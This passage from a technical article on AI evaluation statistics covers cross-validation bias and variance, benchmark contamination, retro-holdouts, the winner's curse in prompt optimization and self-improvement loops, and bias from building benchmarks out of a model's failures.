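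The proof uses a classical result about linear regression with normally distributed noise of constant variance. For given inputs, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line. The model's true error depends only on the coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. The estimate therefore contains no information about whether this model is better or worse than others trained on the same inputs. Cross-validation on a second dataset with the same inputs but new noise would estimate this model's error just as well.

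The inputs themselves make little difference in large samples, even if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations. Bates and colleagues showed that, in this setting, the correlation between the estimate and the model's own error shrinks to zero. The same is true of leave-one-out validation, and of a holdout if the developer retrains on all the data afterwards.

The proof covers only linear regression, although earlier researchers had noticed a weak correlation for other methods too. The distinction hardly matters when a model has few parameters and plenty of data, because every training set yields nearly the same model. It matters more for a procedure like the earlier example, whose three runs had pool error rates of 14%, 18% and 22%. If k-fold validation behaves the same way there as in regression, its estimate will be near the 18% average, whichever run the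 developer plans to release. To estimate that run's own error rate, she can keep a holdout and release the model she scored without retraining it.

### The uncertainty of a k-fold estimate

The usual standard error treats the n results as independent. In k-fold validation they are not, because the same model scores every item in a fold, and each item helps train the models that score the other folds. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula based on a single k-fold run gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the k-fold error for every data distribution.

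With m = n/k items per fold, the variance of the estimate is

σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n.

Here σ² is the variance of the result on one item, ω is the covariance between two results in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between two results in different folds. The usual formula keeps only the first term. Even a small γ can matter, because its multiplier is close to one and does not shrink as n grows. With 100 items, ten folds and an error rate of 20%, σ² is 0.16 and the usual standard error is 4.0 points. If ω and γ are both 0.001, which is a correlation of 0.6% between results, the true standard error is 5.1 points.

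Bengio and Grandvalet first show that an unbiased formula for the variance would have to be a weighted sum of products of pairs of results. If μ is the expected error rate, the expected product is σ² + μ² for a result multiplied by itself, ω + μ² for a pair within a fold, and γ + μ² for a pair across folds. To match the variance, the total weights on these three kinds of product must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. Those weights add up to one, so the formula's expected value is the variance plus μ². Removing the μ² would require the same weights to add up to zero, which is impossible.

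Leave-one-out validation has the same problem, and so does repeating the whole procedure with new folds, since the data are the same. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. Bates and colleagues get more accurate intervals by running further rounds of cross-validation on parts of the data, which is compatible with the impossibility proof because it uses more than one run. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) shows that an unbiased variance estimate also exists in some cases if the developer trains on every possible subset of a given size.

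Repeated splitting makes the estimate more stable. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured the benefit on medical images and fine-tuned language models. In their experiments on real data, averaging over 20 random splits reduced the noise from limited test data as much as a test set up to about 11 times larger would have. They found worthwhile gains well beyond five splits, although a common approximation suggests there is little to gain past that point when each test set holds a fifth of the data. Their measure excludes variation between trained models, so it covers only the noise in scoring them, not the whole uncertainty about a procedure.

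### Balanced labels and leave-one-out validation

Leave-one-out validation has the smallest bias in the table above, but it can fail completely if the items are not independent draws. For example, a learner that always predicts the most common label in its training data has an error rate of 50% in a pool where half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless.

A developer collects 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. When she leaves out a harmful prompt, 49 harmful and 50 harmless ones remain, so the learner predicts "harmless" and is wrong. Leaving out a harmless prompt makes it predict "harmful", which is also wrong. The learner therefore gets all 100 prompts wrong, and the leave-one-out estimate of its error rate is 100%.

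This does not contradict the proof that the method is unbiased. If the builder had drawn 100 prompts at random, an exact 50–50 split would have occurred about 8% of the time. In every other sample, the leave-one-out error estimate is the share of the rarer label, which averages 45.7%. Combining the 8% of samples at 100% with the 92% at 45.7% gives exactly 50%. When the builder fixes the balance in advance, every sample has an even split, so the estimate is always 100%. The labels are also no longer independent, because any 99 of them determine the last.

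K-fold validation has a milder form of the same problem. With ten random folds, a fold with more harmful prompts leaves more harmless ones for training, so the learner predicts "harmless" and is wrong on most of that fold. Its expected error rate is about 62%. With stratified folds, which each contain five harmful and five harmless prompts, the rate is 50%, because any constant prediction is wrong on half of each fold.

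A classifier that reads the prompts will depend less on the label counts, but the effect does not disappear. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested classifiers on random features and random labels. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It should have been 0.5, because no method can beat chance on random data. With leave-one-out validation, logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48. Logistic regression scored lowest because its predictions stayed closest to the average training label, which moves slightly away from the label left out.

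Sampling the labels at random would not solve this version of the problem. The area under the curve compares scores from different models, so it is not an average of separate item errors, and the proof of unbiasedness does not cover it. Austin and colleagues propose removing a random training item with the opposite label whenever an item is held out, which keeps the training balance constant. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median area for logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In the example with 100 prompts, this would leave 49 training items with each label, and a learner that breaks ties at random would be wrong half the time, which is the correct error rate.

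These repairs still give the error rate for the builder's mix of harmful and harmless prompts, so it is more useful to report a separate rate for each kind, as with BioTIER.

### Group-wise folds for related items

Near-duplicates are a more common violation of independence. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 prompts, five from each of 200 templates, and a classifier fails on 3% of prompts from templates it trained on and 20% of prompts from new ones. If the developer splits the prompts at random into five folds, more than 99% of prompts will have at least one other prompt from the same template in the training data when they are tested. K-fold validation will therefore give an error rate of about 3%. Leave-one-out validation has the same problem, because the other four prompts from the template are always in the training data.

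Group-wise folds keep related items together. The developer assigns 40 whole templates to each fold, so every model is scored on templates that were not in its training data, and the estimate is close to 20%. The earlier results then apply to templates instead of prompts. If the templates are independent draws from the pool of templates, the estimate is unbiased for the error of a classifier trained on 160 templates and tested on new ones. Its uncertainty depends mainly on the number of templates (200) and much less on the number of prompts (1,000).

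Random folds are suitable if future prompts will all come from the same 200 templates, and 3% is then the figure the developer wants. Otherwise, she should group prompts by whatever will be new in the target pool. OpenAI's laboratory test has three questions on each of 52 procedures, so its folds would need to keep each procedure's questions together. If the developer groups prompts by attacker and there are only four attackers, she has only four independent results, however many prompts they wrote. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) considers data from several sources. If nobody recorded which prompts share a template, the developer has to search for similar text, and any pairs she misses will still tend to lower the error estimate.

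### Nested validation for tuning

Developers often cross-validate many settings of a training procedure and keep the one with the lowest error. Even if the estimate for each setting is unbiased, the lowest estimate is too low on average, because chance has usually lowered it. In *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-Validation*, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009) used half of 128 patient samples, with measurements of 4,718 genes, to choose how many genes a classifier should use. The best setting had a cross-validated error of 4.7%, but its error on the other half was 8%. In their simulations, the bias was sizable only when features far outnumbered observations.

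Nested validation repeats the tuning inside each training part. For each outer fold, the developer runs a second k-fold validation on the remaining items, picks the best setting, trains a model with it on all those items, and scores that model on the outer fold. The chosen setting can differ from fold to fold, so the average estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the tuning. This takes a lot of computation, since with ten folds at both levels and 20 settings, the developer trains about 2,000 models.

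Tsamardinos and colleagues approximate nested validation without further training. They store every setting's predictions from one ordinary k-fold validation, resample the items at random many times, pick the best setting on each resample, and score it on the items that the resample missed. If the developer looks at the nested estimate, changes the procedure and runs it again, neither method corrects for those changes, because that tuning took place outside the loop.

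### When nobody retrains the model

An evaluator who tests a finished language model does not train a new one for each fold. She may have access to the model only through an interface, and even a developer would not repeat a whole training run ten times to validate one benchmark. The evaluator can still divide the items into folds and average the results, but doing so is no longer useful.

Let eᵢ be the recorded error of the finished model on item i. Since there is only one model, eᵢ is the same whichever fold the item is in. With k equal folds of n/k items, the error rate on a fold is k/n times the sum of its errors. Averaging over the folds means adding up these rates and dividing by k, which gives

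(1/k) × (k/n) × (e₁ + … + eₙ) = (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

When the folds are the same size, averaging their error rates gives the plain average over all the items. Leave-one-out validation gives the same result because each fold is one item. If the folds are unequal, averaging their error rates gives more weight to items in small folds, which changes the estimate without making it more trustworthy.

In the earlier example of a 500-item benchmark, leakage lowered a model's error rate from 30% to about 20%. Ten-fold validation of the finished model would also give about 20%. Some folds might contain fewer of the 200 leaked items than others, but the model had trained on all 200 before the evaluator created the folds. Calling a fold "held out" after training doesn't change what the model has learned, so a holdout protects against leakage only if its items were kept out of training.

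Eve and colleagues note that, for a fixed model, the plain average is already an unbiased estimate of the pool error rate if the items are independent random draws from the pool and the model has had no contact with them. Bengio and Grandvalet's result does not apply here, because one fixed model's results on independent items are also independent, so the usual standard error is valid. Related items still need the adjustment for grouping that Miller applied to MGSM and DROP.

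### Where evaluators do retrain

K-fold validation remains useful for the smaller models used alongside a language model. Many developers train safety classifiers to flag harmful prompts or responses and fine-tune graders on human judgments, and retraining one of these models ten times is often practical. If the training data contain several models' answers to the same prompt, those answers should all go in the same fold, because a grader that has learned from some of them what a good answer to that prompt looks like will judge the others more easily.

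Probes are an even better fit. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as inputs, and researchers might train one to detect whether the model is lying. Training takes little computation, so even leave-one-out validation can be practical. But a probe may have thousands of inputs and only a few hundred labelled examples. Similar conditions produced overly narrow intervals in the simulation by Bates and colleagues and a large tuning bias in the gene example, so researchers should be cautious about both the error bars and the error estimated for the best of many settings.

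Retraining can also be as simple as choosing a prompt, with the language model itself unchanged. If an evaluator picks five worked examples from a dataset to place before each question, she can repeat the choice using only the training part of each split and score the model on the fold left out. This prevents her choice of examples from inflating the score.

When only part of a system is retrained for each fold, k-fold validation prevents only that part from learning from the held-out items. A grader fine-tuned without fold three still starts from a language model whose original training data may have included fold three. A probe has the same weakness, because its input activations may differ between prompts the language model has memorized and prompts it was never trained on.

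## When test items reach the model through training or tuning

Language models learn mostly from web text, and benchmark builders often publish their items on the web, so test items can end up in the training data. Test items can also influence a model that never trained on them if a developer uses benchmark scores to choose between prompts or model versions. The evaluator usually wants the finished model's error rate on the whole pool, and both kinds of influence tend to make the measured rate too low.

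### Routes into the training data

The simplest way for test items to reach a model is as verbatim copies in its training data. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) searched the public training data of other language models for test questions. They found an educational website that reproduced, with answers and explanations, many of the electrical engineering questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The language model OLMo-2 was trained on a dataset that includes the site's content.

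A model can also learn the answers from the texts used to build a test. HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending to a passage, takes many passages from the how-to site WikiHow. For 19% of these items, Godey and colleagues found the correct ending in OLMo-2's training data, directly after the sentence that precedes it in the test. Paraphrases are harder to find because a search for matching text misses them.

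Developers can unintentionally increase the share of test items in their training data when they filter web text for quality. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark items, each with its solution, among 99,965 web documents and ranked all 100,000 with four quality classifiers. The classifier used for OLMo-2's data ranked all 25 of the items from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in its top 5%. Keeping only those top 5,000 documents would increase the 25 items' share of the data twentyfold, from 0.025% to 0.5%.

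That classifier had learned to recognize instruction data and popular explanatory posts, which often pair a short question with a direct answer, much like a test item. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, trained on broader judgments of quality, did not noticeably favour benchmark items. The experiment is small, and the effect may be weaker in practice because real web pages often surround a question with other text.

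Filtering may still help explain why Godey and colleagues found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo-2's data but of only 1% in OLMo-1's. These figures are rough because the search missed reformatted copies and counted generic wording such as "Which of the following statements is true?" as a match. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that estimated contamination rates between 1% and 45% for more than 15 models on six popular benchmarks.

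### How much leakage inflates a score

Let a be a model's accuracy on items that did not leak, and c the share of the benchmark that leaked. If the leaked items are a random part of the benchmark and the model gets all of them right, its expected score is

a(1 − c) + c.

With a = 0.60 and c = 0.30, the score is 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72. The error rate appears to be 28%, but it is close to 40% on the pool.

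Every item in a random fold has the same 30% chance of having leaked, so the expected score is 0.72 in every fold and in their average. The spread between folds doesn't reveal leakage either, because if a model got 360 of 500 items right, the expected spread between random folds depends only on those two numbers. A split can reveal leakage only if it separates the items by something related to leakage, such as publication date.

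A model may not remember every leaked item. If its accuracy on the leaked items is m, the score is a(1 − c) + mc, and the inflation is c(m − a). Godey and colleagues deliberately mixed benchmark test sets into the last stage of training for some of their models. The largest of these models scored 79.8% on MMLU, well short of a perfect score, compared with 52.2% for a version trained without the test sets.

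Leakage in ordinary training data probably has a smaller effect. OLMo-2-7B was 6.2 points more accurate on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the rest. If memorization caused the whole difference, leakage added 0.24 × 6.2, or about 1.5 points, to its MMLU score. This may be an overestimate, because models trained on other data had similar gaps, such as 5.4 points for Mistral-7B. The matched questions may simply be easier, or they may be so common on the web that all of these models trained on them.

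Chai and colleagues measured inflation directly by training matched pairs of models. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on general instructions, but one copy's training data also included benchmark items, each repeated three times. They then compared the two copies on the leaked items, on paraphrases of them, and on other items from the same benchmark. One of the benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. LLaMA-3-8B had these accuracies:

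| Items tested | TruthfulQA, no leak | TruthfulQA, leak | MMLU, no leak | MMLU, leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items | 47.4% | 98.6% | 57.6% | 92.1% |
| Paraphrases of leaked items | 46.7% | 98.1% | 56.5% | 90.1% |
| Other items from the benchmark | 45.2% | 92.8% | 54.9% | 66.9% |

Paraphrasing hardly lowered the inflated scores, so a contaminated model can pass a check that only rewords the questions. Accuracy also doubled on TruthfulQA questions that were not in the training data. The model probably learned a pattern that TruthfulQA questions share, such as how their correct options tend to be worded. The 92.8% is a fair estimate of its accuracy on questions in this style, but does not reliably indicate how truthful it is elsewhere.

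Training on test items can also teach a model something useful. One of Godey and colleagues' contaminated models scored 17 points higher on a medical benchmark that was not in its training mix. The mix did include MMLU, which has medical questions, so part of that gain may reflect real knowledge.

### Why a repaired fault looks like general improvement

Developers have more reason to train on known failures than on almost any other items, because they have already collected them, often with corrected answers, and users will notice if the same mistake returns. Each leaked failure also inflates the score more than a leaked ordinary item would, because the inflation is c(m − a) and a is low. If a model's accuracy on a failure-selected benchmark is 10%, and 30% of the items leak and the model memorizes them, the score rises by 27 points to 37%. The same leak adds only 12 points when the accuracy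 is 60%.

Suppose a model always fails 20,000 of the 100,000 requests in a pool. Its developer collects 200 of these failures as a benchmark and trains the next version on them. If the new version learns only those 200 answers, its benchmark error rate falls from 100% to zero, while its pool error rate falls from 20% to 19.8%. If the training instead fixes a fault that caused 5,000 of the failures, including all 200 in the benchmark, the benchmark error rate also falls to zero, but the pool error rate falls to 15%.

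To tell them apart, the developer needs both new requests that could trigger the same fault and a random sample from the pool. The new requests show whether the repair generalizes, and the random sample shows how much it matters. OpenAI's two measures on user-flagged conversations reflect a similar distinction.

In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026) trained five small language models on problems the models had failed and tested them on other items. Each model attempted a set of mathematics or programming problems, then retried each one it had failed up to eight times. Solutions that passed an automatic check became training data, and each update used two corrected problems, repeated many times.

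None of the five models clearly improved on separate items, which covered the trained subject, less familiar problems and general knowledge. The largest average gain was 0.3 points, and two models lost about 3.4. Updating a model on only two problems is an extreme case, and a larger and more varied set would probably generalize better. But these losses could not have shown up in a score on the corrected problems.

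### Deleting leaked items

An obvious fix is to find the leaked items and drop them. Without access to the training data, an evaluator can use a membership inference detector, which looks for signs that a model trained on a given text. One such detector, Min-K%, checks the words to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the model may have trained on the text.

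Detectors miss some leaked items and wrongly flag some clean ones. If 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items leaked, and a model gets all of those and 60% of the clean items right, it scores 72%, which is 12 points too high. A detector that catches 80% of the leaked items and removes 5% of the clean ones at random leaves 60 leaked and 665 clean items. The model gets all 60 leaked items and 399 of the clean ones right, so its score after deletion is 459/725, or 63.3%, which is still 3.3 points too high.

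Chai and colleagues give the general formula. If the detector wrongly removes a share f of the clean items and misses a share g of the leaked ones, the expected score is approximately

[(1 − c)(1 − f)a + cgm] / [(1 − c)(1 − f) + cg].

In Chai and colleagues' tests, Min-K% missed about 14% of leaked items when they set it to remove 10% of clean ones. In a simulation, they assumed an accuracy of 50% on clean items and 90% on leaked ones. With these numbers, the formula gives 52.5% after deletion if 30% of the items leaked, compared with 62% before. If 80% leaked, it gives 65.3% after deletion, still 15 points too high. Deleting items with a good detector is therefore a reasonable partial fix when leakage is moderate, but it works poorly when most of a benchmark has leaked. The models in these tests had trained on the leaked items during fine-tuning. A detector would probably miss more items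 if each had appeared only once among trillions of words.

The formula assumes that the clean items the detector removes are typical of all clean items. Chai and colleagues warn that they may not be, in which case deletion adds its own bias. A detector that flags predictable text may remove clean questions that the model finds easy. In the example with 1,000 items, suppose the model would have answered all 35 of the removed clean items correctly. The score is then 61.4%, which is closer to 60% only because two errors partly cancel. If the detector removed 20% of the clean items, and the model would have answered all of those correctly, the score would be 54.8%, making the model look worse than it is.

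Chai and colleagues propose keeping every item and changing the model's behaviour instead. They slightly alter the numbers that represent each question inside the model to push its answers towards those of an earlier version with less exposure to the test. For LLaMA-3, this lowered accuracy on leaked TruthfulQA questions from 98.6% to 53.6%, fairly close to the clean model's 47.4%. On leaked MMLU questions, it left the score 16.5 points too high. The method requires access to the model's internals and a suitable earlier version. It could also hide real progress, because a model that has improved since the earlier version should answer differently from it.

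### New items and private holdouts

Scoring a model on questions written after its training ended avoids verbatim leakage, provided the evaluator knows when training, including any fine-tuning, really ended and the new questions are not rewrites of old ones. But benchmark builders have to write new items for each generation of models, and these may be easier or harder than the old ones. A lower score on the new items could mean either that the old items had leaked or that the new ones are harder. Models whose training ended before both sets appeared can help separate these explanations, since leakage cannot affect their scores on either set.

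A private holdout avoids this problem if the builder chooses its items at random before publishing the rest. The private score is then an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on the benchmark's candidate pool, and the gap between the public and private scores is an unbiased estimate of the inflation on the public part. Small holdouts can detect only large gaps. With accuracy around 70%, a builder would need about 1,300 items in each part for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap at the 5% significance level. Secrecy also depends on the companies whose models are being tested, because an evaluator who sends private items through a company's interface gives that company the questions.

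Even a perfectly secret holdout can fail to detect what a model has learned about the benchmark's style. After LLaMA-3 trained on some TruthfulQA items, its accuracy on the other TruthfulQA questions rose by 48 points, and its accuracy on leaked and other questions differed by only about 6 points. An evaluator who looked only at that difference would conclude that leakage had mattered little. To find out whether the model had become more truthful, she would need questions written by other people in another format.

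### Retro-holdouts

Most published benchmarks have no private part. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) propose writing one afterwards, which they call a retro-holdout. They built one for the "Misconceptions" category of TruthfulQA. They recommend basing each new question on a randomly drawn original one, and they used no language models to write the new set, in case this introduced a bias.

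A retro-holdout is useful only if it could plausibly have come from the same source as the original. Haimes and colleagues ran four tests and accepted the new set only if none of them found a significant difference:

| Test | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of three models that predate TruthfulQA | Differences of 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3 points | No difference |
| A fine-tuned language model guesses which set a question is from | 53.7% correct | 50% |
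| People pick out the new question from a group of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
| Similarity in meaning between questions within each set | No significant difference | No difference |

The second test is a sound use of five-fold validation, because Haimes and colleagues retrained the guessing model for each fold.

They then scored 20 newer models on both sets. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Earlier researchers had asked these three models to fill in a missing answer option from TruthfulQA, and the models reproduced it exactly 10%, 12% and 15% of the time, respectively. The model with the most exact matches had the smallest gap. This suggests that how often a model reproduces answer options is an unreliable measure of how inflated its score is, although three models are too few to establish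 a pattern.

Passing the four tests doesn't prove that the two sets are equally hard. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy was more than 7 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference in difficulty. Older models are also weaker, and may score equally badly on two sets even if one is harder for a newer model. A gap of 16 points is hard to explain by an undetected difference in difficulty, but a gap of 3 or 4 points could be explained that way. Haimes and colleagues conclude that developers game evaluations. Their results are good evidence that public availability raised scores, but scores could also have risen because test items were copied into the training data by accident.

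Retro-holdouts take a lot of work to build, since experts may have to revise the questions several times before they pass. When Haimes and colleagues tested GSM1k, a set of new problems that other researchers wrote to match GSM8K, it did not pass. Publishing a retro-holdout also makes it unreliable for models trained afterwards. Parts of the retro-holdout for TruthfulQA have been online since January 2024, so it is reliable only for models whose training ended before then.

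TruthfulQA's builders filtered part of it against a version of GPT-3. Haimes and colleagues had to leave that part out because reproducing it would have required filtering their new questions with the same model, which is no longer available. Anyone who builds a benchmark from a model's failures should therefore keep the model used for filtering, or at least a private random share of the items that passed the filter.

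### When scores guide the choice of a prompt

Test items can leak indirectly even when they are kept out of the training data. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 100 items, and the model's true accuracy on the pool is 70% with each prompt. If the prompts' sampling errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 79% on average. This overstatement is called the winner's curse, and it also affects the best of many cross-validated settings. Prompts scored on the same items have partly shared sampling errors, so the overstatement is usually smaller in practice, but the best score is still too high on average.

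*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for reporting scores after a prompt search. Once the shortlist of prompts is fixed, SIREN takes items that the search did not use and splits them randomly into two halves. It uses scores on one half to weight the prompts, giving better prompts higher weights, and scores on the other half to calculate the weighted average. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results. Because every item helps set weights in some splits and provides scores in others, SIREN's confidence interval accounts for both effects.

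Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They searched for prompts in two ways, at random and with DSPy, a software library for optimizing prompts, and with four computing budgets. This is how far three kinds of report were, on average, from a common reference value, in percentage points:

| Subject and search | Best prompt, same items | Best prompt, held-out halves | SIREN |
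|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN's advantage comes partly from the reference value, which uses SIREN's own weighting rule. Under that rule, a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 11% more weight than one with 30%, so the reference is close to the average accuracy of the whole shortlist. The best prompt's true accuracy can be higher than that average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods differ from the reference partly because of bias and partly because they estimate a different quantity.

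The middle column helps separate the two. It comes from choosing the best prompt on one half of the items and scoring it on the other, so a lucky choice does not inflate it. Subtracting it from the first column leaves 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows, which is a better estimate of the winner's curse in these experiments. This estimate may still be slightly too high, because choosing on half the items sometimes picks a worse prompt.

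The figure to report depends on what the developer will deploy. If she will use the single best prompt, she needs that prompt's accuracy on new items, which SIREN's figure can underestimate. Even a bias of less than a point can matter when she decides whether the new prompt beats the old one.

### Self-improvement loops

The winner's curse can be much larger when a system keeps changing itself and reuses the same few items to judge every change. In Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites after receiving examples of its failures. The loop scored them on a selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured the real change on a further 600 items that the loop never used.

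Hu and Tang model how much of a winner's lead is real. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of s, and the noise that differs between candidates has a standard deviation of e, the real share of the lead is s²/(s² + e²). For example, if s is 2 points and e is 6, the real share is 10%. The best of four candidates would then appear about 6.5 points better than the average candidate, but would really be about 0.65 points better. Using more test items reduces e, which increases the real share.

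Hu and Tang planned their main study in writing before the first run. They tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. The final selection scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 held-out items when there were 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. When one model learned to sort customers' banking questions using 16 selection items, its selection score rose by 12.5 points, while its held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which was within the margin of error.

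Using more items sometimes led to better instructions as well as less biased scores. On TREC, a question-classification task, the smaller model gained 13.7 points of held-out accuracy with 16 items and 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K, a larger selection set made no clear difference. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably help either, and some rejected too many real improvements.

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a widely known prompt optimizer. With 16 selection items, the gain on TREC was 38.8 points by GEPA's own scores but 19.2 on held-out data. On the banking task, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. These gaps are a reason not to quote the scores that an optimizer uses to make its choices. They don't discredit GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

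Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing between updated models on one set of items and scoring them on another. In a side experiment, they used the same results for both, and picking the best of three candidates overstated the chosen model's performance by 2.09 points. With only one candidate, there was no overstatement because there was no choice to make.

A small set of items that the loop has not used can remove the bias from its reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 such items, which took 128 evaluations, compared with 1,280 for the loop. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error was mostly noise, so measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

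### Reusing a holdout safely

The estimate from such a set is unbiased only the first time. If the developer changes the loop after seeing the result and scores it again, the set gradually becomes another selection set. Scores alone can reveal a lot about hidden answers. In a contest with 1,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, a contestant could submit 400 random answer sheets, reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, and take a majority vote on each question. Each sheet is then barely better than chance, but the vote gets about 69% of the hidden answers right, compared with half on new questions.

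Two methods from 2015 limit this by restricting what each score reveals. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed one of them, the Ladder, for contest leaderboards. The organizer publishes a new score only if it beats the best published score by more than a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the contestant receives the old best score. With a margin of 3 points, the 400 random sheets would usually change the leaderboard only once or twice, so the contestant could not tell which of the other sheets had scored above 50%.

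Blum and Hardt proved that the possible error in the best published score grows very slowly with the number of submissions. But the guarantee is weak for a benchmark of ordinary size. With k submissions and n items, the bound is proportional to the cube root of ln(kn)/n, which is about 0.23, or 23 points, for 400 submissions and 1,000 items.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout compares each model's score on the training items with its score on the holdout. If the two are within a slightly randomized threshold of each other, the developer receives only the training score and learns very little about the holdout. If they are further apart, she receives the holdout score with random noise added. Each of these larger gaps uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, she needs a new holdout. She can therefore make many comparisons as long as few of them reveal overfitting.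 For a finished language model, an evaluator could use a benchmark's public items in place of the training items and its private items as the holdout.

Both methods limit how far a reported score is likely to be from the truth, but neither makes it unbiased. They also don't help if the holdout items are in the training data, because the scores are then inflated before the first submission.

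## What happens when items are kept because a model failed them

When a builder keeps items because a model failed them, the benchmark error rate can be far above the pool error rate, even if nothing has leaked and the grader makes no mistakes. The gap depends on the rule for keeping items and on which model the evaluator tests afterwards.

### A pool of 10,000 requests

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 hard requests and 9,000 easy ones. A model has an error probability of 0.5 on each hard request and 0.02 on each easy one. If it answers every request once, it fails about 500 hard requests and 180 easy ones, so its pool error rate is 680/10,000, or 6.8%.

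A builder samples one response to each request and keeps the requests that the model failed, which gives a benchmark of about 680 items. Hard requests make up 10% of the pool but 74% of the benchmark, because the model was 25 times as likely to fail a hard request as an easy one.

The builder kept only items that the screening model failed, so the model's recorded error rate on the benchmark is 100%. If an evaluator runs the same model again, with draws independent of those used for selection, it fails on average half of the 500 hard items and 2% of the 180 easy ones. That is 250 + 3.6 = 253.6 failures out of 680, or 37.3%.

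The developer trains a new model that fails hard requests with probability 0.3 and is no better on easy ones. Its pool error rate is (300 + 180)/10,000, or 4.8%. On the benchmark, it fails about 150 hard items and 3.6 easy ones, for an error rate of 22.6%.

If the developer compares the old model's recorded error rate of 100% with the new model's 22.6%, the new model seems to have cut the error rate by 77 points. Rerunning the old model would have produced 63 of those points. The other 15 are a real improvement on the selected items, but the improvement on the pool is 2 points.

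The same calculation works for any pool. Let p be the screening model's error probability on an item and q the error probability of the model being tested. An item enters the benchmark with probability p, so for a large pool the expected error rate on fresh draws is

mean(pq)/mean(p) = mean(q) + cov(p, q)/mean(p).

The first term on the right is the tested model's pool error rate. The second is the bias, which depends on the covariance between p and q, a measure of how strongly the tested model tends to fail the same items as the screening model. When the screening model is tested on its own failures, the covariance is the variance of p. In the example, this gives a bias of 0.0207/0.068, or 30.5 points. For the new model, the bias is 17.8 points. If a model's failures had no relation to the screening model's, the bias would be zero, but nobody could tell this from the benchmark alone.

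Builders can use stricter or looser rules than a single failure. In the same pool, these are the expected results:

| Rule for keeping an item | Items kept | Share that are hard | Screening model, fresh draws | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10,000 | 10% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Failed at least one of four draws | 1,636 | 57% | 29.5% | 18.0% |
| Failed a single draw | 680 | 74% | 37.3% | 22.6% |
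| Failed both of two draws | 254 | 99% | 49.3% | 29.6% |

Requiring two failures removes nearly all the easy requests that got in by chance. The screening model still passes half of the remaining requests, because it doesn't always fail the hard ones. The benchmark error rate is now even further from the pool error rate.

### Regression to the mean

The fall from 100% to 37.3% is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of results selected for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. A failure on one draw reflects both the item's difficulty and chance, and the bad luck usually doesn't recur on the next draw, even though the item is just as difficult.

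If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, rerunning it will reproduce the 100% error rate. Regression to the mean then appears once something changes the answers, such as a little further training. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, found this while training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict what short computer programs print. The training exam had 889 programs that the model had failed in all four attempts. When rerun later, the untrained model got 12 of them (1.3%) right. After one round of training, four separately trained copies averaged 13.0%.

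Schröder then wrote a new exam of 2,340 programs without filtering them by the model's answers. Accuracy on it was 8.3% before training and 8.7% after the first round, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.6 to +2.3 points.

The new exam also shows where the earlier gain came from. On the 2,146 programs that the untrained model got wrong, accuracy rose by 3.8 points, or about 82 programs. On the 194 that it got right, accuracy fell by 37.1 points, or about 72 programs. The gains and losses nearly cancel, but an exam made only of the model's failures would have missed the losses.

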